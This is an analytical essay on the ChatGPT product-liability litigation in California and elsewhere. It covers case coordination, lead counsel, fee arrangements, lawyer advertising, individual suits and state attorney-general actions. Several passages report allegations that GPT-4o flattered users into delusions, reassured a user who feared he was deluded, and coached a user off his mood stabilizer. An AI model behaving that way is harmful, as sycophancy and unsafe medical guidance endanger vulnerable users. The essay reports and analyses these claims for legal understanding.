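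The petitioners overstated how much the eight cases had in common. They told the court that the suits involved the same defendants, the same design features and even the same version of ChatGPT, with no "appreciable differences" except the users' ages, whether they had died, and some of the legal claims. All eight users had used GPT-4o, but OpenAI kept changing the model. Adam Raine died before the sycophantic update of April 2025, and Allan Brooks's delusion began after OpenAI had withdrawn it. They also attributed "AI-related delusional disorder" to every user, even Raine, whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, sensibly introduces the petition as "a partisan presentation".

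The practical argument was stronger. SMVLC and TJLP estimated that preparing the eight cases for trial would mean questioning at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 lay witnesses under oath. If each plaintiff questioned the same 20 employees separately, OpenAI would face 160 depositions instead of 20. Coordination saves much less on the lay witnesses, who are presumably relatives, friends and colleagues of particular users. The savings on experts fall in between, because one specialist can explain GPT-4o's training in every case, but a psychiatrist who has studied Jacob Irwin's medical records can't say much about Hannah Madden.

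The petitioners said that nobody had filed an answer and that discovery had not begun. The claim about discovery was doubtful for *Raine*, because OpenAI was asking the family for footage of Adam's memorial services that autumn. OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint 11 days after the petition, so *Raine* was clearly ahead of the other cases by the time Murphy heard the matter.

The two groups also told the court that, beyond the eight existing cases, they were investigating "dozens of other potential claimants" and expected to sue in more counties. The prospect of more suits made a single judge more useful, because each suit would otherwise get its own schedule and its own ruling on the same legal questions.

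The petitioners' argument about settlement was weaker. Under the legal test, a court considers whether the cases would settle soon anyway, which would make coordination pointless. The petitioners said it was too early to tell, and argued instead that mass torts almost always settle through a state coordinated proceeding, a federal MDL or a class action. That pattern is weak evidence that coordination helps, because courts coordinate most large mass torts whether or not it helps them settle. Two months later, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the petitioners' Character.AI cases, even though those were in separate federal courts in several states.

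### Two names for the litigation

The petitioners called their proposed proceeding "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but Murphy's order uses "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" and gives no reason for the change. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Case Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) Log*, the official list of these proceedings, includes a warning that names may change during review.

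The petitioners' title describes an injury, implying that ChatGPT damaged people's minds, while the court's describes a legal theory under which ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI disputes both claims. The court's title fits the whole group of cases better, because Suzanne Adams's estate is suing over a killing, but the title has no legal effect.

### Why OpenAI said yes and Edelson's clients said no

The Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, assigned a judge in December 2025 to decide the petition (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). Before the hearing on 30 January, OpenAI and Sam Altman filed a brief supporting the petition. The Raines and First County Bank, both represented by Edelson, filed an opposition. The Superior Court of California's order records these positions but not the grounds for either. Daily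 Journal reports that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected but does not give the reasons, so any account of either side's motives is interpretation.

OpenAI's position is easier to explain. It faced suits in four counties, so without coordination it could have won on the product question before three judges and still have had to go through discovery and trial before the fourth. Coordination could also delay the cases. Murphy canceled a 19 February hearing on OpenAI's own motion to pause proceedings because his order had already paused them. The disadvantage for OpenAI is that coordination makes suing cheaper for the next plaintiff, who can use documents and experts that other lawyers have already paid for. The number of suits almost tripled in the following ten months.

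Edelson most likely objected because of the delay. *Raine* was the oldest case, and a pause would be harder on its family than on someone who had sued in January. Edelson also stood to lose control over which OpenAI employees to question and when, since lawyers appointed by the judge usually make those decisions in a coordinated proceeding. Fees may have mattered too, because firms in such proceedings often have to give up part of what they earn to pay for shared work.

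The firm also had reasonable arguments that its cases were different. First County Bank is suing on behalf of a woman who allegedly never used ChatGPT, and has named Microsoft as a defendant. *Raine* names unidentified OpenAI employees and investors, though the petitioners dismissed this as "a difference of timing, at best" because they planned to add such defendants themselves. Under *McGhan*, none of these differences was likely to prevent coordination.

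Joining a coordinated proceeding also adds risk for a strong case. One judge's view of whether ChatGPT is a product, or whether an expert on GPT-4o can testify, will probably apply to every case in the group. If Edelson had kept *Raine* separate, a bad ruling in one of the other suits wouldn't have bound the Raines.

### Judge Murphy's order

Murphy found that the cases were complex and suitable for coordination, but he did not discuss the factors individually or say why he had rejected Edelson's objections. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all twelve as wrongful death suits, but five were brought by people who had survived.

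The order recommended San Francisco as the location and named the First Appellate District as the court that would review the trial judge's decisions. This could matter beyond the twelve cases because a published decision by any California appeals court binds the state's trial judges unless another appeals court disagrees. The appeal from *K.G.M.*, the social-media verdict, goes to the Second District because that trial was in Los Angeles. Two appeals courts may therefore decide how far California law treats software design like the design of a physical product, and they could disagree.

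In the order, Murphy found only that the cases were similar enough for one judge to manage. He decided nothing about what OpenAI knew or could have foreseen. Some lawyers read too much into the order. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) tells AI companies that "We couldn't have known" is no longer a winnable argument. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* more carefully calls the coordination a "significant procedural development".

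OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (27 February 2026) that the court would assign a judge within days and later choose lead counsel for the plaintiffs, whose lawyers had told the court they intended to file new cases. OpenAI asked readers to "reserve judgment", saying that initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances. That is a fair general point about complaints, but OpenAI holds many of the records that would supply the missing details.

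### Judge Schulman's leadership team

The proceeding went to Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court. According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (4 August 2026), he approved a leadership structure that the lawyers had proposed jointly. It has eleven posts. The duties in the table are the usual ones in mass litigation, but Schulman may have divided the work differently.

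| Post | Number | Usual duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-lead counsel | 4 | Set strategy, argue the common motions, direct the questioning of company witnesses and negotiate with the defendants |
| Liaison counsel | 1 | Pass orders and notices between the court and all the other plaintiffs' lawyers |
| Steering committee | 6 | Review documents, prepare experts, draft briefs and do other work that the co-leads assign |

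The firms' announcements and press reports cited here confirm only one of the eleven. The Lanier Law Firm says in *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* that its managing attorney is one of the four co-leads. She signed the Shamblin complaint and the petition as Katheryn Rachel Lanier. Her firm joined only one of the seven November suits, so the number of her clients probably doesn't explain her appointment. The firm says she co-led the trial team in *K.G.M.*, and very few lawyers have persuaded a jury that an app's design injured someone.

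SMVLC, Tech Justice Law and Edelson are natural candidates for the other posts, since SMVLC and Tech Justice Law brought most of the early cases and Edelson brought the first. But none of them is certain to have a seat, especially Edelson, whose clients opposed the proceeding. If Edelson helped propose the structure, that would suggest the firms had settled their differences by August.

The choice of leaders can affect what evidence the other plaintiffs get. Suppose the co-leads have one day to question an engineer who worked on GPT-4o's safeguards. Lawyers for the bereaved families would want to spend most of that time on how ChatGPT responds to talk of suicide. Allan Brooks's lawyers would want to know why it kept calling his mathematics a breakthrough. If the co-leads concentrate on suicide, Brooks's lawyers may not get a second chance to question the engineer. Each plaintiff's lawyers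 normally keep control of that person's own evidence, such as medical records and family testimony.

When Schulman appointed the lawyers, he wrote that he expected them "to work together collaboratively and without undue disagreement or delay" and to avoid duplicating effort and expense. He said he would restructure the team if they failed to cooperate. The dispute over coordination may have prompted this warning, although judges often say something similar. His concern about expense was reasonable. The Lanier Law Firm counted 19 coordinated suits when it announced the appointment, so there was more than one leadership post for every two cases.

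When Judge Gonzalez Rogers chose leaders for the federal social-media cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers had also agreed on a structure, and nobody objected. But she wrote in *Case Management Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) that she was concerned that some applicants had stopped seeking co-lead posts after consulting other plaintiffs' lawyers. She questioned them about it in court. An agreed list saves the judge from settling a contest, but the lawyers may have traded posts for reasons that have little to do with who would serve the clients best.

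She later changed the team, so Schulman's threat to do the same is credible. *Case Management Order No. 9* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, kept two lawyers, Lexi Hazam and Previn Warren, as co-leads. It moved two steering committee members who were already leading the California proceeding into new posts as liaisons with it. JCCP 5431 may need similar liaisons, because several suits against OpenAI are in federal court.

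### How lawyers get paid for shared work

A firm that spends a year questioning OpenAI's engineers helps every plaintiff, including clients of firms that did none of the work. Judges in mass litigation usually compensate firms for this shared work through a *common benefit fund*. Each firm that recovers money pays a percentage of it into the fund, which the judge later divides based on the hours and expenses each firm recorded for the shared work.

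Suppose a family settles for $1 million, its lawyers are due 40%, and the judge has set the contribution to the fund at 8%. The lawyers would normally pay that $80,000 out of their $400,000 fee. The family would still receive $600,000, less the costs of its case. If the plaintiffs recover nothing, the fund stays empty, and the leading firms go unpaid for their work and lose the money they advanced for experts.

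These percentages are only illustrative, and MLex's account of Schulman's order doesn't mention payment. The arrangement encourages the leading firms to invest in the case, but also to bill more hours than the case needs, because other firms' fees will help pay for them. In an AI copyright case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Appointing Interim Co-Lead Counsel* tries to control overbilling by requiring lead lawyers who want to keep their posts to report the time and money they have spent. They must also tell the judge privately whether outside investors are funding the litigation.

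### The position in December 2026

Focal News counted 33 coordinated suits on 1 December 2026. Three of the newer suits came from Tech Justice Law, which announced them on 16 October and said it expected them to join the proceeding. One is for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026.

Habib's case shows that the litigation no longer matches the petition's description. According to the lawsuit, he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from the service. His family will therefore have to prove that a later model was defective, and OpenAI's admissions about GPT-4o will help them less. In its announcement, Tech Justice Law still describes the coordinated claims as about GPT-4o. The different model probably won't keep the case out of the proceeding, since *McGhan* allowed coordination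 across several manufacturers' implants, but it may require more experts and company witnesses.

**Rulings on the claims.** No decision on a demurrer is known. The petitioners had predicted that OpenAI would file one in each case, probably relying on the First Amendment. Focal News still described the product question as open in December. Schulman could follow the method Judge Kuhl used in the social media cases in Los Angeles County Superior Court, which was to test one master complaint and three sample short forms. The November complaints already share so many paragraphs that a master complaint would be easy to write. OpenAI can cite Kuhl's dismissal of the product-liability claims in the social media cases, but another trial judge's decision doesn't bind Schulman.

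Murphy's pause left the existing disputes over evidence unresolved, and Schulman has made no known ruling about chat logs. Both sides have reason to ask for one, since Adams's estate wants conversations that it says OpenAI has refused to hand over, and OpenAI wants the users' medical histories and the rest of their chats. In a February statement, OpenAI promised to seek only information relevant to each case. The plaintiffs can quote that promise if OpenAI again asks for something like the memorial footage. The petitioners had expected the court to need rules for exchanging electronic records and orders protecting private ones. They also thought it "virtually inevitable" that each side would challenge the other's experts under *Sargon*, a California decision that requires judges to exclude speculative expert opinions.

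No trial date is known. In the social-media cases, about 27 months passed between Kuhl's ruling on the demurrer and the date she set for the first bellwether trial. If Schulman ruled in January 2027 and his cases took as long, the first jury trial would start in spring 2029. His cases could go faster because they have far fewer plaintiffs and most involve only one company to investigate. But an early appeal on whether chatbot output is speech could add a year or more.

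No settlement or negotiations in the coordinated cases are publicly known, though parties often keep such talks confidential. Neither side has much basis yet for estimating what the cases are worth, because they don't know whether strict liability applies, which experts can testify, or what a jury would award for a death that followed months of conversation with a chatbot.

### Cases outside the proceeding

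The federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate remains outside Schulman's control. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* page reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the suit because it was largely "parallel" to First County Bank's case, which the estate denied. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected OpenAI's argument on 13 April. OpenAI must therefore defend itself over the killing in two courts, which it had hoped to avoid by supporting coordination.

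Edelson also chose federal court for its Tumbler Ridge suits, less than three months after Murphy overruled its clients' objections. It may have wanted to stay out of a proceeding that other firms might lead, but federal court is also an ordinary choice for Canadian plaintiffs suing an American company. Plaintiffs' lawyers mostly control this choice. When someone from another state or country files a state-law injury suit in a California court, federal rules usually prevent a California-based company from moving it to federal court.

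The Tumbler Ridge suits include product-liability claims, according to Edelson PC (2026), and OpenAI has already asked the federal court to dismiss them. That court could therefore decide before Schulman does whether California law treats ChatGPT as a product. Its ruling wouldn't bind him, but the winning side would cite it.

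## Recruiting clients, and the firms that joined during 2026

By late 2026, firms that had no part in the first cases were advertising for ChatGPT clients, and some had filed suits. At least eleven states had also sued OpenAI, some with help from private firms.

### How a reader becomes a client

Suppose a woman reads a news story about Allan Brooks and is reminded of her husband, who stopped sleeping last year while ChatGPT praised his theory of gravity. She searches for "ChatGPT lawsuit" and finds a law firm's page, perhaps *AI Chatbot Lawsuits* from Gibbs Mura, an Oakland firm that represents more than 500 families in social-media cases. She can quickly tell whether to keep reading because the page lists the harms it covers: suicide, self-harm, delusions and psychosis, violence against friends or family, and the sexual exploitation of minors.

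Below the list, the firm describes several lawsuits, including those of Megan Garcia, Hannah Madden and Kate Fox. SMVLC and TJLP brought those three, but Gibbs Mura doesn't name the lawyers, so a visitor could easily assume the cases were its own. The firm also answers five common questions. All five answers end by suggesting that the reader talk to a lawyer, though the one about changes in someone's mental health first recommends seeing a professional.

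Other firms lead with their own cases. Edelson PC tells readers that they "may have a legal claim" if a chatbot harmed them or a relative, and offers a free case review. Aylstock, Witkin, Kreis & Overholtz (AWKO), which has a long record in drug and product cases, uses an essay by one of its partners, Sam Geisler. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (Geisler, 2026) tells a client's story, defends the legal theory behind his suit, and ends by inviting families with similar experiences to call.

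If the woman fills in Gibbs Mura's form, she gets a short questionnaire and then a call from the firm. Firms rarely publish their screening criteria, but they will probably ask whether the chat logs survive, which version of ChatGPT her husband used, what treatment he had, and how badly he was hurt. They also need dates, because California generally allows two years to sue over an injury or a death. Someone harmed in May 2025 would normally have to sue by May 2027, which gives the firms a good reason to advertise now.

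A firm that doesn't want to run a case can refer the client to another firm and take part of the fee. In California, the client must agree to that split in writing after a full written explanation, and the lawyers can't raise the total fee just to pay for the referral. A referral may help the client, since the firm with the most visible page isn't necessarily the best at trials. But the fee split also rewards lawyers for finding clients, even if they do little else.

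The last step is signing a contingency agreement, which in California must state the lawyers' percentage, how expenses affect the client's share, and that the fee is negotiable. Gibbs Mura promises clients that they "owe nothing unless we get you compensation", and Edelson makes a similar promise. Both promises are about the firm's own bill. A plaintiff who loses in California may still owe some of the defendant's court costs, such as filing and deposition fees, so she may want to ask who would pay those.

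### What lawyers may advertise

US lawyers could hardly advertise until 1977, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* that the Constitution protects truthful advertising by lawyers. A 1985 decision, *Zauderer*, is more relevant to the chatbot pages. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised for women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The Court held that lawyers may advertise for people hurt by a particular product if the ads are truthful. But it let Ohio punish him for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe litigation costs.

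The rules are tighter for approaching clients directly. A California lawyer who reads about a teenager's death generally can't phone or visit the parents to offer paid representation, because grieving people are easy to pressure, but can publish a web page for them to find. Florida also bars lawyers from writing to accident victims and their families for 30 days after the accident, a rule the Supreme Court upheld in 1995. The Court gave nonprofit lawyers more freedom in *In re Primus*, a 1978 case about free legal help from a civil-liberties group. That ruling might protect Tech Justice Law when it works alone, but the argument is weaker when its partner hopes to earn a fee.

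California lets lawyers say they concentrate on a field, but they can call themselves certified specialists only if the State Bar or an organization it accredits has certified them. The Schenk firm's label "AI injury attorneys" probably complies, because it describes a field and doesn't mention certification.

Lawyers also can't make false or misleading claims about themselves. Edelson says it has filed more "cutting-edge" lawsuits against AI companies than any other firm, which nobody can check without knowing what counts as cutting-edge. It also claims to have brought the first wrongful death case against an AI company, which is wrong. Whether that error breaks the rule probably depends on how much it would matter to someone choosing a lawyer.

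### The case for and against the advertising

Business and tort-reform groups have complained for years that mass-tort advertising frightens people and brings in weak claims. The best evidence that it frightens people comes from drug cases. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission warned seven law firms and companies that find clients for them that some television advertisements about prescription drugs might be deceptive. One concern was that frightened viewers would stop taking medicine they needed.

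A frightening page about ChatGPT is less dangerous in that way, because hardly anyone needs a chatbot for their health. But some of its readers have only recently recovered from delusions. They may read the page's explanation for their illness before they hear a doctor's, and a person with bipolar disorder who blames only the software might neglect treatment. The defense could also ask at trial whether the plaintiff started blaming ChatGPT before or after reading the advertisement.

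The complaint about weak claims is reasonable in general, since an online form makes it easy to sign people up. It applies less to the ChatGPT cases than to the social-media cases, because a user who says the chatbot called him a prophet should usually have the messages, and a firm can read them before it sues.

Plaintiffs' lawyers answer that families could not sue without contingency fees. This is hard to dispute, since very few families could pay by the hour for the dozens of depositions that SMVLC and TJLP expected in their first cases. But contingency fees help only people whose cases a firm expects to be profitable, and Paul Hebert says he couldn't find a firm to take his.

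### Private suits from May to October 2026

Hebert's case is one of several that brought in a new kind of injury, plaintiff or lawyer.

| Plaintiff | Date of suit | Lawyers | Alleged harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Hebert | 6 May | None | Psychological harm and a crisis at home |
| Michael Lines | By 5 July | Tech Justice Law and SMVLC | Delusions and a suicide attempt that he survived |
| David Rosenthal | By 13 July | AWKO | Mania and several weeks in hospital |
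| Bowen Wan's family | October | The Schenk Law Firm | Death after advice about epilepsy medication |
| Mathias Habib's family | 14 October | Tech Justice Law and SMVLC | Suicide at 15 |
| Mariah Hill | 14 October | Tech Justice Law and McKool Smith | Psychosis |
| Garrett Works | 14 October | Tech Justice Law and McKool Smith | Psychosis |

Paul Hebert founded the AI Recovery Collective and wrote a book about dependency. According to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*, he spent months approaching firms that represent other plaintiffs in the coordinated proceeding, but none took his case. He wrote the 54-page complaint himself and filed it as a related case.

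Hebert describes an "iatrogenic spiral" (in medicine, iatrogenic harm is harm caused by treatment), and psychosis is not his main allegation. He alleges that in May 2025 GPT-4o directed him to lock down his home while he had a firearm. Dependency and delusion may be hard to separate here, because someone who barricades himself on a chatbot's instructions may well believe in a danger that doesn't exist. Without a diagnosis, though, a lawyer would find it harder to prove the injury and value it, which could be one reason firms declined.

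He also alleges that he told OpenAI in writing four times between June and August that he was suicidal, and got no answer. He sent those messages after the crisis in May, so OpenAI's silence can't have caused that crisis. The messages could matter for the later months, since he says the harm lasted until August.

One of Hebert's claims is intentional infliction of emotional distress. Judge Conway dismissed that claim in *Garcia* partly because the conduct was aimed at Sewell and not at his mother. Hebert was the user, so he doesn't have that problem, but he still has to show that OpenAI acted outrageously and either meant to distress him or recklessly ignored the risk. He may be able to use documents that the lead lawyers obtain from OpenAI, but he would probably have to find and pay his own expert on what ChatGPT did to him.

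Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, told ChatGPT about his diagnosis. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) reports that his lawyers call his suit the first to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people. Tech Justice Law's complaint, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, quotes him telling GPT-4o in March 2025 that he believed he was "the son of man". When he worried that this was "a crazy delusion", GPT-4o answered that doubt was "part of the journey". He attempted suicide at the end of that month.

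Lines's case is different because he had told ChatGPT his diagnosis and medication, whereas a heater company sells the same heater to everyone and can't know who is buying it. OpenAI can reply that treating every user with bipolar disorder as a patient in crisis would insult the many who are well. That is a good reason not to refuse to discuss religion with them, but it does little to justify not suggesting a doctor to a man with that diagnosis who says he is Jesus and fears that he is deluded.

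OpenAI's better argument is that Lines was already ill. He had a manic episode on a flight on 10 February, and the airline diverted the plane to remove him. About three weeks later, he told ChatGPT that he was the son of man. His lawyers say that his messages had already turned religious and disjointed, and that ChatGPT's long answers fed this. But the episode on the plane makes it hard to argue that the March conversations started his illness. Lines claims only that ChatGPT "exacerbated" it, which is easier to prove.

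He also brings a claim of *negligent undertaking*, which applies when someone who had no duty to protect a person chooses to do so and does it carelessly. A passer-by needn't direct traffic around a crash, for example, but one who does must take reasonable care. OpenAI's public promises about recognizing distress could support such a claim. The risk is that a company could avoid this liability by promising less.

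David Rosenthal, 39, of Washington state, began writing poetry with ChatGPT in June 2025. According to Geisler, it persuaded him that he was a writer of unmatched talent. Rosenthal later told it that he was done with his mood stabilizer. ChatGPT allegedly told him how long the drug would stay in his body and offered to help him wean off it, without telling him to ask his doctor. Three days later he was involuntarily hospitalized with mania, which his doctors allegedly linked to ChatGPT.

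Stopping a mood stabilizer can bring on mania, so the advice gives his lawyers a familiar medical explanation. But people who are becoming manic often decide that they no longer need their medication. OpenAI could argue that he was already ill when he asked, and three days is a short time for the advice to have been the cause.

Geisler defends "AI-induced psychosis" as a new name for a new harm, much as lawyers once needed a name for repetitive stress injuries. He writes that the term doesn't require a jury to believe that AI created an illness "from nothing", only that a flattering design materially contributed to a breakdown in a vulnerable person. This claim is sensible and fits the research much better than the catalyst theory does. But "induced" suggests that the chatbot started the illness, and an ordinary reader of a firm's website will probably take it that way.

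The lawyers for Lines and Rosenthal both rely on OpenAI's admission about the sycophantic update of April 2025, but Lines attempted suicide about four weeks before the update came out, and Rosenthal started using ChatGPT about a month after OpenAI withdrew it. The two cases may help each other more than the admission helps either one, because together they allege similar behavior in versions from before and after the one OpenAI withdrew.

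### Suits over medical advice

Rosenthal's and Wan's cases both include advice about prescribed drugs. In another suit, parents say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died after taking it. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general cites that case in the state's own suit.

The injury is easier to explain in these cases than in most of the others, because a toxicologist can say what a drug does and nobody has to settle whether chatbots cause psychosis. The alleged defect is also simpler. The claim is that ChatGPT gave a wrong or dangerous answer, whether or not the answer was flattering.

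The law may be less helpful to the plaintiffs. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that product liability didn't cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check them. OpenAI can argue that the same reasoning applies when ChatGPT gives a wrong answer about a drug.

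The plaintiffs can fairly reply that the publisher printed one text, written by someone else, for every reader, whereas ChatGPT composed its answer for one person who had described his own medication. That is much more like a consultation, but the comparison could make ChatGPT look like a service and weaken a strict liability claim. Negligence may therefore suit these plaintiffs better than the product claims that lead most of the complaints.

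### The October suits and McKool Smith

Tech Justice Law announced the suits by Hill, Works and the Habib family together. Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic, and both are recovering. Bernard and Hendrix list a fourth suit from the same day, brought by James Gates, and attribute a dozen earlier complaints against OpenAI to Tech Justice Law.

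The main new element in the Hill and Works cases is the law firm, McKool Smith, which made its name in patent and commercial trials rather than injury work. It has experience questioning engineers and explaining technical evidence to juries. Its arrival suggests that a firm with plenty of other work thinks these cases are worth the risk. Its lawyer Radu Lelutiu said the suits showed "the AI arms race must be stopped", though a court could not order that in either case.

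The Habib family makes the stronger causal claim. They say Mathias was at the top of his class and had no history of mental illness, and that ChatGPT led him unprompted into conversations about life as suffering. According to Tech Justice Law, the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. That supports the family's claim, but teenagers can hide distress, and failing to find another cause doesn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause. The logs should at least show who first brought up the idea of life as suffering.

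### The states' own suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office also named Sam Altman as a defendant (*Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC*, 2026). The plaintiffs' firm Keller Postman says in *Florida files first in the nation lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that it is the state's outside counsel.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each suing in its own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), reposted from the newsletter Platformer. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas sued later that month. California sued in November.

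The eight states mostly accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers by calling its products safe. The hardest part of the private cases is proving that ChatGPT caused the harm, as Jacob Irwin must do to win damages for his illness. A state can win a deception case by proving that OpenAI misled the public about the risk. The suits cite suicides, delusions and bad medical advice as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also object to the age rating OpenAI gave its app and to its collection of children's data. Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

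The attorneys general sued separately, though they could have filed one joint case. Iowa's Brenna Bird said that separate suits let each state use its own consumer law, and Nebraska's Mike Hilgers told Opsahl that he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury. OpenAI now has to defend similar claims in many courts at once, with no JCCP or MDL to coordinate them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that the states are applying to AI the methods they developed against social-media companies.

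OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. It asked for rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The protections are relevant to what OpenAI tells parents today, but much less relevant to promises it made before introducing them.

California's claim is broader. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. A *public nuisance* is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health or safety of a whole community, and states have used this theory to sue the makers of opioids and lead paint. California's courts rejected the school districts' nuisance claims against social-media companies, but those rulings may not block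 the attorney general's claim, because the attorney general doesn't have to show the special injury that other plaintiffs do.

### Who represents the eight states, and for how much

Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states share counsel, and large parts of their complaints are identical. Their counsel is probably the Los Angeles firm Kibler Fowler & Cave. In *Retention of Special Counsel*, a letter dated 29 April 2026, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general asked permission to hire the firm to investigate and perhaps sue OpenAI. The letter is good evidence of Iowa's plans, but it doesn't mention the other seven states or show that the request was approved.

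Iowa proposed to pay the firm a contingency fee. The percentage for the OpenAI case isn't public, but for a case against WhatsApp, the Iowa Attorney General's Office agreed to pay Keller Postman 25% of the first $10 million recovered, then 20% and then 15% of amounts above that. Iowa's *Transparency in Private Attorney Contracts* law limits such fees, although a council of state officials can waive the limits by unanimous agreement.

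This arrangement also came from the social-media cases. Newton (2024), writing for that council, confirmed that Iowa could hire Cooper & Kirk on a contingency basis against Meta, Snap and Alphabet. Edelson has helped Minnesota and Utah sue TikTok, and Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* reports that the firm typically charges states 20%. Private clients usually pay a third or more.

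Business groups make more specific objections to these contracts than to advertising. In *Privatizing Public Enforcement* (2020), published by the US Chamber of Commerce's legal-reform institute, Nash, Smoyer and colleagues argue that a lawyer acting for the government must be neutral and can't be if the fee depends on the result. The American Tort Reform Association's *Attorney General Transparency* lists state laws that cap the fees or require open bidding. Iowa's letter can fairly be criticized over bidding, because the office said that a procurement process was "not feasible" and gave little explanation.

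Hilgers defends using outside firms with the same argument injury lawyers make, that Nebraska's office is tiny compared with the companies it sues and the firms bring money and expertise it lacks. California's Supreme Court took a reasonable middle course in 2010, when it let public bodies use contingency lawyers in a lead-paint nuisance case as long as government lawyers kept control of it.

The conflict would be sharpest in settlement talks. OpenAI might offer a state either a large payment or a smaller one with expensive changes to ChatGPT. The states want to stop conduct they call dangerous (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*), but a firm that earns a share of the money would gain more from the large payment. It would matter most then whether the public lawyers really control the case.

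### How many private suits there are

The best dated total comes from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI litigation. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) gives an unofficial count of "around 80" tort and state suits against OpenAI in the United States as of 15 October 2026, excluding 29 copyright suits.

The blog lists ten states, but Pennsylvania seems to be a mistake, because its link leads to a complaint against Character.AI. Subtracting the nine or ten state suits leaves about 70 private ones. In November 2025, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed eight product-liability suits against OpenAI, the Raines' and the seven from that month. The two counts use slightly different categories, since "tort" can also include defamation, but that difference is far too small to explain the growth.

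The blog's figure of about 70 covers private injury suits against OpenAI in US courts on 15 October 2026. The Tumbler Ridge shooting had produced 37 suits by the end of September, which would be about half of the total if the blog counted each complaint separately. The number of separate incidents behind the suits is much smaller than 70.
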